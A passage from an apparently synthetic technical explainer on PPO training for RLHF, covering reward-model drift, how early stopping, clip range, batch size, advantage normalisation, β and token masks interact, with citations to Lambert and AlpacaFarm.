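By the start of the sixth iteration, the reward has risen again but the win rate has fallen to 53%. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the drop is unlikely to be noise. The KL from the old policy is still small, so the problem is accumulated drift, and lowering the learning rate again would probably only delay it. The developer returns to the policy from the start of the fifth iteration, and can either end the run there or continue with a larger β and a reward model retrained on the policy's recent answers.

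### How the controls interact

In the constructed run, early stopping ended each iteration at about the same KL, which hid the high learning rate. Logging the number of completed steps reveals it. If early stopping triggers on almost every batch, the learning rate or the planned number of steps is probably too high.

A low learning rate can also hide a poor clip range. If ratios rarely leave the clipping interval, runs with clip ranges of 0.1 and 0.3 may look the same. A difference could appear if someone raises the learning rate or adds epochs, so the clip range needs retesting at the new settings.

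Batch size affects several controls at once. Doubling the batch size but not the minibatch size doubles the number of steps, which can increase the KL up to fourfold. Doubling both keeps the number of steps the same and reduces the noise in each gradient. Lambert recommends larger batches as one of the easiest ways to stabilise RLHF, but notes that changing the learning rate can't fully compensate for a different batch size in PPO.

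Smaller minibatches can also destabilise the advantages, because many PPO programs normalise them within each minibatch, and a small minibatch gives noisy estimates of their mean and spread. *AlpacaFarm* found that this caused instability and so normalised advantages across the whole batch. If a run becomes unstable after a change in minibatch size, it may therefore need whole-batch normalisation rather than a tighter clip.

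*AlpacaFarm* notes that the right β also depends on when the run ends. The policy has less time to drift in a short run, so a smaller β may work. If a developer extends the run, that β may be too small.

Masks can interfere with early stopping, because a masked token loses its gradient but usually still counts in the KL average. A token with a ratio of 10 has a k2 value of 2.65 nats, so 57 such tokens out of 10,000 are enough to push the average past a limit of 0.015. Training on the whole batch would then stop because of tokens the mask had already excluded. Logging KL with and without the masked tokens shows whether the rest of the batch has also moved too far.
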